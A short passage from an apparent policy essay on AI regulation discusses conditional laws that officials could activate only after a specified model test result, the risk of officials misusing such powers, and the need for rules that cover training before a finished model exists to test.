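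A government could still save restrictions for later by passing the law in advance and letting officials use it only after a specified test result. Winter and Bullock include such conditional rules among their flexible options. Even then, free-market critics would expect officials to look for reasons to use the power, but they could read the conditions and challenge their misuse in court. For the models Barnett fears most, the law would also have to cover training, and officials would have to act before there was a finished model to test.
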